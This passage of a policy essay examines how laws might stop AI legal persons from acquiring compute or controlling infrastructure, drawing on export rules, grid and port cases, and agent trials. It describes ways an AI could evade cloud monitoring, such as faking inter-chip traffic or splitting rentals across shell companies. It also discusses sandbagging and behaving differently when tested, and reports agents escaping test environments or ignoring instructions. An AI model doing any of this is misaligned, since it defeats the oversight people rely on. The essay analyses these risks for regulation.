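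The AI Diffusion Rule went further by steering countries towards renting. It would have capped most countries' imports of advanced chips at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s each between 2025 and 2027. But countries could have got round the cap by working with cloud companies that the American government had vetted, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). The rule would also have led cloud companies to ask some customers whether they meant to export the model they were training, as Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains. The same question would be worth asking an AI legal person, because it would take the trained weights away with it.

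On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

BIS has traditionally controlled the movement of goods, but no goods move when a customer logs in from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would address this by counting remote access as an export, and would let BIS penalise cloud companies that ignored its rules. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House passed the new version by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Gear Live. In August, Chip Briefing's *Weekly* described the Senate as likely to pass it too, but there is no sign that it has.

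The Cloud Security Act is milder. It would let cloud companies choose whether to report a suspicious customer, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), although one of its sponsors, Josh Gottheimer, said that adversaries should not escape the export controls by "simply renting what they can't buy".

The Bureau of Industry and Security has meanwhile used its power over chip exports to put conditions on renting. Since January 2026, anyone applying for a licence to send certain chips to China has had to list any remote users who are based, or have parent companies, in China or seven other places. Its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers foreign data centres that supply more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. ByteDance's Malaysian cluster would exceed that limit about a hundredfold. Data centres that already had such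 customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to keep serving them, or risk losing access to American chips.

As Tan explains, the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because domestic chip sales are not exports. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control foreign customers who rent there, but not an AI legal person created under American law. An asset-class ban would therefore need a separate rule to cover renting.

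### What a cloud company can tell about a job

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim propose that cloud companies check their largest customers much as banks check theirs. The government would set a compute threshold and update it as technology changed. For customers above it, cloud companies would verify identities, keep records, and report those that were high-risk to the government.

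Heim and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that a cloud provider can estimate how much compute a job has used and whether the job is training a model or running one. They say it can do this mostly from information it already has, without reading the customer's code or data.

The maximum amount of computing a customer can do with rented chips is easy to calculate. A customer that rents 1,000 B200 chips for 30 days gets 720,000 chip-hours. At the B200's top speed, that allows at most about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, whatever the customer claims to be doing.

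It is harder for a cloud company to tell what type of job a customer is running. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange data constantly, whereas chips that search for prime numbers can each test different numbers and hardly communicate. Measuring the traffic between chips would therefore help the company tell Salib and Goldstein's harmless prime-seeker from an AI training a successor. But an AI that knew about this test could slow its training to make the traffic look different, or generate pointless traffic during harmless jobs to make the test useless.

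Even records of this kind reveal private information that a rival would like to have, such as when a company began a large training run and how long it lasted. The threshold limits the intrusion because most customers never rent enough chips to reach it. Reports could also go to a government office that had to keep them confidential.

Checks would take a larger share of revenue from small cloud companies. Suppose a checking system costs $500,000 a year. A company that rents out 1,000 chips at the price above earns about $28 million a year, so the system would take less than 2% of its revenue. A company with 50 chips earns $1.4 million and would lose more than a third. Exempting small companies would solve that problem, but it would attract the customers who most wanted to avoid checks. ChinaTalk has heard many accounts of Chinese customers persistently asking smaller, specialised cloud companies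 for compute, and nobody knows how many of those companies agreed.

A customer can also split its order. Tan warns that foreign companies could spread training over several clusters, hide their owners behind shell companies and disguise where they connect from. An AI could rent 10,000 B200s by taking about 300 from each of 34 cloud companies, staying below the 12 million TPP limit at every one. Training a single model across 34 sites would be slow, because the sites would have to exchange data over long-distance networks. Small experiments and copies of the AI itself are much easier to spread across sites.

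The government would therefore have to add up the reports from all cloud companies, including those for orders well below the threshold. That would work if the AI rented under its own name, but if it used 34 shell companies, someone would first have to find out who was behind them.

### Sharing profits with the owner of the chips

An AI legal person could use compute without buying or renting any. Suppose a human-owned drug company has 10,000 chips, and an AI agrees to do the company's research for 40% of the profit. The AI then suggests that the company train a better model to speed up the work. The company would keep 60% of any extra profit, so it would have good reason to agree.

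Most of the rules discussed so far would not cover this partnership. The AI owns no chips or shares, so neither a ban on ownership nor the 50 percent rule would apply. A limit on its share of the company's funding would not apply either, because the AI contributes labour, not money. A ban on renting would cover the partnership only if the ban treated the AI's work as payment for processing time.

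The Supreme Court's test in *Henderson*, which is based on who directs the use of a gun, would cover the partnership if the AI chose the jobs. It might not if a human manager approved each job, even if the manager always followed the AI's advice.

The November export rule is worded more broadly and covers compute that a data centre provides, directly or indirectly, "to or for" a Chinese company. A ban with the same wording could cover a training run that the drug company carried out for the AI's benefit. The company would reply, perhaps correctly, that the new model was for its own research.

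The most reliable way to cover the partnership would be to bar both the company and the AI from training a more capable successor without official approval. A ban on any use of compute "for" an AI would be too broad unless it exempted the chips that every AI employee runs on while it works.

The Malaysian deal shows how a customer might cause chips to be bought without buying them itself. Aolani had about $100 million of hardware when it planned the $2.5 billion expansion for ByteDance. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* notes that it was not entirely clear who was funding it. Aolani says that its customers neither own the chips nor have any claim over them. Even so, a long contract with a rich customer could persuade lenders to finance chips that a small company could not otherwise afford. An AI legal person with a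 good income could get chips bought in the same way without owning them. Regulators could look for this by asking the operator of each large data centre who had promised to pay for its capacity before it bought the chips.

### Whether the ban should leave renting open

The Chinese cases support the view that renting makes a ban on buying ineffective. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for restricted buyers. Renting has cost less upfront than buying and, until recently, was usually legal.

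But perhaps the ban should aim to move AI legal persons out of private data centres and into rented, supervised ones, where the supplier could notice a training run and stop it. Egan and Heim value the precision of controls on rented compute, because a government can limit how much a customer uses instead of deciding once whether it can buy chips.

The Chinese cases don't test that idea, because hardly anyone was supervising. The American government had the power to make chip export licences depend on who rented the chips abroad, but until November 2026 it had used that power only in the limited January rule. Tan suggests it may have held back partly to keep a bargaining tool and to be able to see what Chinese developers were doing. American intelligence agencies can collect some information from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad, though how much they learn this way is not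 public.

The cloud companies' interests are a greater obstacle. A supplier that cuts off a large customer loses the income and may still owe money on the chips. Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the November rule threatens projects that depend on Chinese demand. Tan adds that foreign data centres might turn to Chinese chips to avoid American checks. An AI legal person could be just as valuable a customer, so the law could not rely on suppliers to turn it away voluntarily.

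Supervision would also have to be faster than under the export rules. The November rule gives existing data centres 90 days to get a licence, enough time for an AI to complete several one-month training runs. A law on AI customers would have to require approval before any large job began and include a power to suspend a job within hours.

The law could guarantee each AI legal person enough processing time to keep running, so that it could still trust its contracts. Only a court could take that time away, but officials could suspend anything above it. An AI and its copies would have to share one guarantee.

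## What infrastructure cases show about operating without owning

The owner of a power grid or a port often pays another company to run it. An AI legal person barred from owning critical infrastructure might therefore seek work as a contractor, and could end up with more control over the equipment than the owner has. Governments have already dealt with foreign companies and software suppliers in this position.

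### The Philippine power grid

The Philippine state owns the country's transmission towers and wires, but in 2007 it auctioned the right to run them. A group that included State Grid, China's state-owned power company, won with a bid of $3.95 billion, according to the Daily Tribune editorial *Our grid has a China problem* (2026). The group's company, the National Grid Corporation of the Philippines (NGCP), received a 25-year concession.

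A separate law, the Philippine Congress's *Republic Act No. 9511* (2008), gave NGCP a 50-year franchise to "operate, manage and maintain" the grid. Filipinos must own at least 60% of NGCP's capital. NGCP appears to comply, since State Grid owns 40% and two Filipino businessmen hold the rest through another company.

State Grid's influence may be greater than its stake. Senator Marcos (2023), in *A Resolution Directing the Appropriate Senate Committee to Conduct an Inquiry*, listed several facts that she said had emerged at hearings or showed Chinese control:

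- NGCP can switch any transmission line or power station on or off remotely.
- Its board cannot do business without a State Grid representative, unless State Grid has already missed two meetings.
- It had never had a Filipino chair.
- Until 2018 all its chief technical officers were Chinese, although the constitution requires Filipino executives.

These are a politician's arguments for an inquiry, not findings. But the Daily Guardian's *Rep. Luistro warns* reported that the company's own 2024 filing still listed Chinese nationals as chairman and chief technical officer.

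The company that maintains the control software may have the most direct access. NARI, a Chinese state-owned company, supplies the hardware and software that NGCP uses to monitor and switch the grid. Ibañez and Quesada, of a Philippine climate institute, recount testimony that NGCP replaced equipment from ABB, General Electric and Siemens with NARI's a year after taking over. The former head of TransCo, the state company that owns the wires, told legislators that NARI had repeatedly repaired the system from China. NGCP has denied that anyone has ever accessed the grid's controls remotely, according to BusinessWorld's *NGCP says no instance of remote access to grid*, and NGCP's president described State Grid as only a technical adviser.

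An audit might have settled the dispute, but the energy regulator told legislators that NGCP had hesitated to give auditors full access. BusinessWorld's *Senate panel threatens NGCP with franchise review* reported that an earlier head of the regulator had suggested a separate contract for the cybersecurity audit because it needed very specialised skills. Auditing an AI contractor would probably be even harder, since its behaviour depends on model weights that nobody can simply read.

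### Attempts to take back control

The government first responded by restricting people. In 2015 it declined to renew the work visas of 16 Chinese experts at NGCP, according to The Strategist, an Australian security website. Visa rules would not affect an AI, or a supplier that did its repairs from abroad.

The franchise law gives the president a stronger power, to take over the grid temporarily, with compensation, in a war or other emergency. The Daily Tribune asked whether Filipino engineers could restore the whole grid in a crisis without Chinese technical help, and got no answer. A legal right to replace an AI operator would also be of little use if nobody else knew how to run the equipment.

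In *An Act Amending Republic Act No. 9511*, Gatchalian (2025) proposed that NGCP keep building and maintaining the lines but lose "system operation", meaning real-time control of power flows, voltage and frequency. An AI ban could use the same distinction, allowing an AI legal person to design substations or schedule repairs while someone else decided which lines carried current.

The government also tried to buy a stake in the grid operator. Its investment fund, Maharlika, planned to invest 19.7 billion pesos on the Filipino side, which would have left State Grid's shares unchanged. In November 2026 the operator's listed parent said Maharlika was no longer pursuing the deal, according to *What NGCP loses in failed Maharlika deal* (Lelis, 2026). A day later, *Maharlika to miss P35-billion investment target for 2026* (Ta-Asan, 2026) described the deal as on hold.

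Nobody has proved that China has a secret way to shut down the Philippine grid, and the grid's known failures have more ordinary explanations. Gatchalian blames NGCP for a blackout of several days on Panay island in January 2024, saying it failed to order cuts in demand during a two-hour window. The Philippine record is good evidence of how much access an operator and its suppliers can gain, but it doesn't show that they have used that access to cause harm.

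### Ports at Darwin and Panama

In 2015 Landbridge, a private Chinese company, obtained a 99-year lease on the port of Darwin in northern Australia. The port is across the harbour from a base that hosts about 2,000 US Marines a year. Landbridge runs the port and collects its revenue, but the land remains public. Australian law at the time exempted the deal from compulsory foreign-investment review because the seller was a territory government and the buyer was a private company. The federal government ended that exemption the following year.

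Later reviews did not recommend cancelling the lease. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Review* concluded that existing monitoring was sufficient and that the government did not need to change the lease. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still promised in 2025 to return the port to Australian ownership. Landbridge responded in April 2026 by starting a case against Australia at the World Bank's investment tribunal.

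In November Landbridge denied that it was negotiating a sale and said it would continue the arbitration, according to The Maritime Executive's *Darwin Port Arbitration Proceeds as Landbridge Denies Lease Negotiations*. The lease has about 88 years left. The Strategist's *Not just commercial litigation* argues that the government could end it unilaterally, but that finding a trusted replacement would be harder.

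From 1997 Panama Ports Company, a subsidiary of the Hong Kong group CK Hutchison, ran the ports of Balboa and Cristóbal at either end of the Panama Canal. Its 25-year concession let it handle cargo and charge for the service. It never ran the canal's locks, which belong to a state agency, although American politicians often spoke as if it did. Panama renewed the concession in 2021 for another 25 years.

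In January 2026 Panama's Supreme Court ruled that the concession was unconstitutional. The state took over the ports the next month and brought in subsidiaries of the shipping companies Maersk and MSC to run them temporarily. CK Hutchison's subsidiary is seeking at least $2 billion in arbitration. Panama recovered control quickly because other companies already knew how to run container terminals. Other companies might not know how to run a power grid whose control software an AI had rewritten.

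Both disputes show why a government should settle the terms for removing an AI contractor before hiring it. UTS's *Chinese companies are increasingly taking on foreign governments* (2026) notes that many similar claims are pending and could make political decisions expensive. A contract with an AI legal person could set the compensation in advance and let the state suspend access immediately, with any dispute over payment resolved afterwards.

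### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike, an American security company, had no lease or concession over the computers that its software crashed on 19 July 2024. Its customers had installed the software, called Falcon, to detect intruders. Falcon runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer, and CrowdStrike could send new detection settings to it automatically. Customers could delay new versions of Falcon, but not these settings.

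That morning an update made Falcon look for a 21st item of data where there were only 20. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines could not restart normally, and people had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

Governments mostly left the company and its customers to deal with the consequences. A US House committee questioned a CrowdStrike executive, who apologised. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike, and in 2025 a judge in Georgia let the airline pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass. CrowdStrike began releasing such updates in stages and gave customers more control over when to install them.

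CrowdStrike stopped the machines by accident. An AI contractor might also cause great damage by mistake, especially if many copies of it made the same change at once. Releasing changes to a few sites first would limit that damage, but it would be less useful against an AI that behaved well at those sites because it knew they were a test.

### What case reports leave out

These cases cannot show how often operators misuse their access, or whether companies that own their infrastructure run it more safely, because journalists and legislators usually examine an operating contract after something has gone wrong or two governments have fallen out. State Grid also owns part of the grid companies of Portugal, Italy and Greece, and there is no public evidence that it has sabotaged any of them. CrowdStrike had routinely sent out detection settings for years before an update caused a disaster. The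 cases could also understate the risk, because a hidden way into a control system does not appear in case reports until somebody finds it.

Even contracts that go well can increase dependence. *China's view of Europe's energy system* (2026), a brief from the EU research institute EUISS, argues that Chinese investors in European grids create a preference for Chinese-made equipment. An AI that advised a utility on purchases might likewise favour software that only it and its copies could maintain.

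### One contractor and many utilities

A managed service provider is a company that runs other organisations' computer systems. It might install updates, manage passwords, make backups and watch for intruders, usually remotely. To do this it needs administrator access, which often lets it change almost anything on the customer's machines.

Small utilities have good reason to hire an outside security provider, because a town water company may have only a handful of staff and cannot employ its own security team. A provider that serves forty such companies can access all of their systems with the same tools. If each company supplies 5,000 people, the provider's contracts affect 200,000. Usually, none of the forty would be large enough to be on the infrastructure list that CFIUS uses.

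In July 2021 a criminal group called REvil exploited this structure by breaking into software made by Kaseya, an American company. Managed service providers used the software to administer their customers' computers. Kaseya said that the attack reached fewer than 60 of its direct customers but up to 1,500 businesses that those customers served. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop closed most of its 800 or so shops because a supplier of its tills used the software.

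Electricity grids are exposed in the same way. A contractor with remote control of thirty 50-megawatt solar farms could disconnect 1,500 megawatts at once, even though no single farm would seem very important to the grid. Data centres in northern Virginia dropped about that much demand in July 2024.

A ban on AI legal persons owning infrastructure would not affect any of these contracts. A limit on control would have to count every site that an AI and its copies could reach, including through another contractor.

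### AI in plants and networks today

Most of the generative AI that infrastructure operators have described advises staff. Pacific Gas and Electric's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California uses a program that searches its technical documents. In 2025, California's grid operator began testing a program that summarises reports of planned outages for staff. In both cases a person decides what to do with the result, and neither program can operate equipment.

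Other kinds of AI already control equipment directly. In 2025 the oil company Aramco and the Japanese automation company Yokogawa announced that several AI agents were controlling part of a gas-processing plant at Fadhili in Saudi Arabia. They reported that the agents had cut the use of steam and of the chemical that removes acid gases by 10 to 15%, and electricity use by about 5%. These figures come from the system's buyer and seller, and cover only part of one plant. Energy companies also use software to charge and discharge batteries automatically, and phone companies let software adjust their antennas without an engineer approving each change.

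For decades, ordinary programs have adjusted the output of power stations every few seconds to keep a grid's frequency steady. Engineers can work out in advance what such a program will do, which they cannot do as reliably for a system that has learned its behaviour.

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, has used a scale to describe the difference between advice and control:

| Level | Who decides |
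|---|---|
| 0 | People, without AI |
| 1 | People, with information from AI |
| 2 | People, choosing among options that AI recommends |
| 3 | AI, under human supervision |
| 4 | AI, with no human involvement |

A system can move up this scale without any change to its software. If engineers accept an AI's recommendation 500 times in a row, they may stop checking it, and level 2 becomes close to level 3. A contract that gave an AI legal person an "advisory" role would therefore not prove that the AI lacked control. A better test would be how often staff had rejected its advice and whether they could do the job without it.

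In December 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, the NSA and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. They recommended that operators:

- establish that AI is worth its risks for a particular job before using it
- send data out of the control system to the AI, where possible, instead of giving the AI permanent access to the controls
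- keep a person responsible for decisions that affect safety
- maintain a safe way to switch the AI off and carry on without it

The agencies were particularly doubtful about letting large language models make safety decisions. Their guidance is voluntary and written for companies that use AI as a tool, so it does not cover an AI that holds the contract itself.

### Laws about access and operation

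Several binding laws already cover people and companies that operate infrastructure without owning it.

Texas passed the Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act in 2021, after a company owned by a Chinese billionaire planned a wind farm near an American air force base. The act bars businesses and public bodies from making contracts that would give companies from China, Iran, North Korea or Russia direct or remote access to, or control of, infrastructure such as the electric grid or a water treatment plant. It covers companies that have their headquarters in one of those countries or are owned or controlled by their citizens. Adding AI legal persons to the contractors it covers would be simple.

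But the act exempts access that the customer allows for product warranty and support. The remote repairs that NARI is said to have made in the Philippines would probably have qualified. An AI could ask for the same access to fix its own software, so an AI ban should allow support only through a connection that the customer opens, watches and closes.

The European Union's NIS2 directive imposes duties instead of excluding anyone. Managed service providers must manage security risks, including those from their own suppliers, and give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. Maximum fines must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The directive's definition of an entity includes any legal person that national law recognises, so it could cover an AI legal person without amendment. However, it generally exempts companies with fewer than 50 staff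 unless their turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. An AI with no employees could therefore serve dozens of utilities and remain exempt.

North American grid standards come closer to regulating access by individuals. Before a contractor's employee can work on the more important control systems, the utility must confirm the person's identity and check seven years of criminal history. Utilities must also be able to see when a supplier is connected remotely and to cut the connection. Since April 2026, similar rules on suppliers' remote access have covered less important sites. A new AI would have no record to search, which is also a problem for background checks on gun buyers, but a utility could cut off an AI's connection as effectively as a human's.

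The strictest rules concern nuclear reactors. Whoever owns the plant, only an individual with an NRC licence, or a trainee under supervision, may work the controls. Applicants must pass a written examination, an operating test and a medical examination. The licence lasts six years and covers a particular plant. An AI could not pass the medical examination, so these rules would keep it from the controls even though they don't mention AI, but it could still advise the licensed operator.

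| Rule | Would it bind an AI legal person working as a contractor? |
|---|---|
| Texas act | Not as written, unless the AI had the wrong owners or headquarters |
| NIS2 | Yes, if it was large enough |
| Grid access checks | Unclear, because they assume a human employee |
| Control of suppliers' connections | Yes, through the utility |
| Reactor operator licences | Yes, by excluding it from the controls |

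### Excluding an AI contractor

A complete ban on AI legal persons working in infrastructure would deprive small utilities of a possible source of cheap expertise, including help against hackers. If the savings at Fadhili are typical, plants would also use more energy and chemicals than they need to. AI legal persons would lose a large market for their labour, and with it part of their reason to keep trading peacefully.

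The ban might not make utilities safer. Suppose an AI legal person offers to balance a city's grid, and a human-owned company offers to do it with a copy of the same model. A rule based on legal status would exclude the AI legal person and allow the company, although the risk of a mistake or sabotage would be much the same. The AI legal person might be easier to hold to account if it had assets that a court could seize.

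American electricity companies have made a similar complaint about a recent order restricting foreign grid components. *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* (Trabish, 2026) reported that they supported the order's aim but wanted restrictions based on what a component can do, not where it comes from. Their own costs give them a reason to argue this, but the argument is strong for AI contractors, because the model's access to the equipment matters more than who holds the contract.

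A law based on access could let any AI give advice and do routine maintenance, but require official approval before an AI could change the settings of important equipment. Each approval would cover one version of one model. The utility would have to practise running without the AI, perhaps for a week each year, so that it would still be able to end the contract.

The law could also limit the total capacity one model controls, however many companies use it. If the limit were 1,500 megawatts, a model that already ran twenty 50-megawatt solar farms could run ten more. After that, a utility would have to use a different model or human staff.

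## What tests and incidents show about AI agents obtaining compute

A ban on acquisitions by AI legal persons would prevent little unless an AI system could find a seller, pay and take delivery, and would choose to do so. There is good evidence on whether an AI can obtain compute when told to, a little on whether it does so unasked, and almost none on whether it would obey a law against it. These are separate questions, and answering the first two would not settle the third.

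### Tests of obtaining money and compute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a set of tests called RepliBench to measure the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet, including obtaining money and compute. Some tasks involve passing financial services' identity checks, and others buying processing time from a cloud company.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives success rates on 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

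The five best models that summer were strongest at the early stages, obtaining money and compute, but struggled to copy themselves onto the compute and keep their access to it. The institute reported results by stage, without separate results for identity checks, so a good score on obtaining money and compute does not mean that models usually pass those checks.

The early stages matter most for an asset-class ban. An AI legal person that had lawfully bought a data centre could hire engineers to install its software and would not need to hide.

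The tasks are simplified, though, and an AI that wanted to copy itself secretly would have to complete several real ones in a row. If it had a 60% chance at each of four steps, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. With ten independent attempts, it would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once, but any failure might alert somebody. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate itself in the real world, or that it would try to without being asked.

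These scores are also old, since the newest models in the report came out in October 2025. Current models would probably score higher, given how fast the time horizons METR measures have grown since then.

### Shops run by AI agents

Some companies have given AI agents real money and a business to run. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over a messaging service.

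Claudius depended on Andon Labs to make its purchases. Its email tool could not reach the outside world, and Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler, as Anthropic later explained. Andon's staff also restocked the fridge. Claudius lost the most money when it bought a large number of metal cubes, which had become a joke among the staff, and sold them for less than it had paid.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and extra shops in New York and London. Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic still gave Claudius no way to pay online, so that it would have to check with a person before each purchase.

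Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager to stop it from handing out favours. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The manager used the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. An official who used AI to review purchases by AI legal persons could face the same problem.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines run by AI agents in several companies' offices. Together the machines sold more than $14,000 of goods, but none of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though Andon's staff intervened regularly. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Wall Street Journal reporters later got a similar machine to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A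 Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

This gullibility is a separate reason to bar AIs from owning certain classes of assets, because someone who wanted weapons or chips might be able to talk an AI that owned them into giving them up.

### Luna and Mona

Andon Labs gave its next agents more freedom to spend. It took a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and told an agent, Luna, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to open a store there. Luna had a company credit card and a budget of $100,000. Luna had the shop ready for opening day but failed to schedule any staff, SFist (2026) reported.

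In April 2026 Andon opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged electricity, an internet connection, job adverts and accounts with wholesalers, among other things, according to Landymore (2026), *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. It also found unusual customers. One man paid $952 for 300 vouchers so he could give away coffee, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

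Mona often made odd purchases, including 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits. Willison (2026) quotes Andon's account of Mona ordering 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. Andon attributes these purchases to the limited amount of text Mona can hold in its working memory, saying it loses track of earlier orders once the record of them drops out.

People still did a good deal in both businesses:

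| Task | What the agent did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Mona read the lease and listed what needed doing | Andon signed the lease for Luna's shop |
| Staff | Both agents advertised jobs and chose whom to hire | Andon is the legal employer of Luna's staff |
| Stock | Both agents chose and ordered goods | Andon approves Luna's significant purchases |
| Daily work | Mona sends the baristas instructions | The baristas make and serve the coffee |

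Moneywise is the source for the point about purchases, and Fortune (2026) for the point about employment. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote and needed a reminder.

Legally, Luna and Mona resemble the automated companies in Argentina's bill, in which software runs a business that belongs to a legal person. The agents themselves are not owners, tenants or employers. The trials show what agents do with a company's money, but an agent might behave differently with its own.

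Neither business has made much money. When Good Morning America reported on the shop, Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 of it. Rent is around $7,500 a month. Mona's café took in more than $5,700 in its first few weeks but had less than $5,000 left from a budget of over $21,000, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Much of the spending was on one-off costs.

By November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days. Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that on many days the cost of running Mona equaled or exceeded the café's revenue. If Mona had to pay for its own computing, it would have no money left on those days to buy coffee beans, let alone train a successor. Renting 1,000 leading chips for a month costs about $2.4 million at the Datasection price, roughly 420 times the café's revenue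 in those first weeks.

Running a café is probably a poor test of how much an AI could earn. Current models are much better at writing software than at ordering bread, and an agent that sold software would not have to pay rent or baristas. The trials are better evidence that agents can find suppliers and place orders than that they will continue to earn little.

### Payment systems for agents

Until recently, an agent that wanted to use a paid online service usually had to stop and fetch a person. Somebody had to fill in the registration form, enter a card number and prove that they were not a robot. 凤凰网's *AI终于能自己花钱了，曾让半个互联网崩溃的公司，给Agent做了个支付宝* (2026) describes how a protocol called x402 removes those steps:

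1. The agent asks a server for some data or a service.
2. The server replies with a price and the terms of payment.
3. The agent pays.
4. The server supplies what the agent asked for.

Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, plans to build wallets for agents on this protocol. A person or company would control the main wallet and give each agent a smaller one with a fixed sum, perhaps $10. In August 2026, users could only reserve a name for their wallet, with payments to come later.

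A spending cap would limit what an AI could acquire without anyone judging each purchase. A leading chip rents for about $3 an hour, so a wallet capped at $10 would cover roughly three hours, and renting 1,000 chips for a month would take 240,000 such wallets. But the owner of the main wallet sets the caps, so an AI legal person with its own account could set itself any limit unless the law imposed one.

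Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched a service in June 2026 that lets AI assistants trade and move money (Riley 2026, *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money*). The UK AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI systems to financial services. It found that the share of new tools that let an AI carry out transactions, instead of only reading data, was already growing between December 2024 and July 2025. The institute relied on the publishers' descriptions and did not check that the tools worked.

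There still seems to be no well-documented case of an agent paying for its own computing. The closest thing is a platform that the cryptocurrency network Solana announced in November, on which agents can buy computing power without a person approving every step (Faisal, 2026, *Solana Launches solana.ai, Letting AI Agents Trade, Pay and Buy Compute*). The announcement shows that Solana expects agents to buy compute, but it isn't evidence that any agent has done so.

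These systems would make a ban harder to enforce even if every company that used them were honest. Sellers use the registration form that slows agents down to find out who their customers are. A chip company that replaced the form with an automatic payment would need another way to identify its customers.

Agents can hire people through ordinary recruitment, as Luna and Mona did. Mona used LinkedIn and Indeed. An AI legal person could recruit a purchasing manager the same way, and a worker who bought chips for it would be a straw buyer.

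### Whether agents do it unasked

In the RepliBench tests, researchers told the models to obtain compute. By December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate itself spontaneously.

Andon Labs watched for the same tendency in the AI agents running its vending machines. The agents tried to enter new markets and find more customers, as the company had asked, but they never sought more power than the business called for. None refused maintenance or resisted being shut down. One AI manager wrote about its "empire" and its "nuclear" authority over payments, but its actions didn't match that language.

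This is somewhat reassuring, but seven machines are a small sample. Even if one deployment in three would eventually produce an agent that grabbed resources, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing none in seven. A much lower rate would matter too. If there were 100,000 AI legal persons and one in a thousand tried to acquire compute for its own purposes, 100 would be trying.

It is also hard to say when an agent has acted without being asked. A customer who pretended to have a budget of $1 million asked one vending-machine agent to find new machine-learning algorithms. The agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asking about licensing some, and a human reviewer stopped it. That agent was only acting on a customer's request, but an order to make a profit could lead a more capable agent to buy chips for itself, if it worked out that a better model would earn more.

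Andon's office assistant, Bengt, came closer to acquiring something an AI could use to improve. It traded Amazon purchases for training data, according to Latent Space's interview with Andon's founders. This anecdote comes from the company that runs Bengt, and it is unclear whose idea the trade was. An asset-class ban would not have covered the trade, because training data is not compute.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that some of their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. A ban on buying compute would not have covered these incidents, since the agents used computers without acquiring them.

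Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found no model that wrote about intending to underperform, but in a few cases a model noticed the test and acted differently. Models now suspect they are being tested much more often. A model seeking compute might deliberately do badly on tests of its ability to obtain it, or avoid taking it while people were watching.

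Having agents run a real business does not entirely solve this problem. Anthropic had told Claudius that it was communicating by email, but Claudius discovered that its messages were going through the office chat system. *On Running a Real Business*, an essay written in Luna's name on the website of Luna's shop, answers people who doubt that the experiment proves anything. An agent that can write such a reply has good reason to think people are watching it.

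### Whether an agent would obey a ban

No published trial seems to have told an AI agent that the law forbids it to acquire compute and then given it a reason to do so anyway. The shops offer a few related cases:

- An Anthropic employee asked Claudius to agree a price in January's onions in advance. Claudius and its AI manager were ready to sign until somebody told them that an American law of 1958 bans such contracts. The manager then cancelled the deal.
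- After hearing about shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire a member of staff as a guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It backed down when a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone.
- A buying agent called Vendo refused requests for firearms and marijuana, Fortune reported.
- Andon's vending-machine agents often gave discounts after receiving explicit instructions not to, because customers kept asking.

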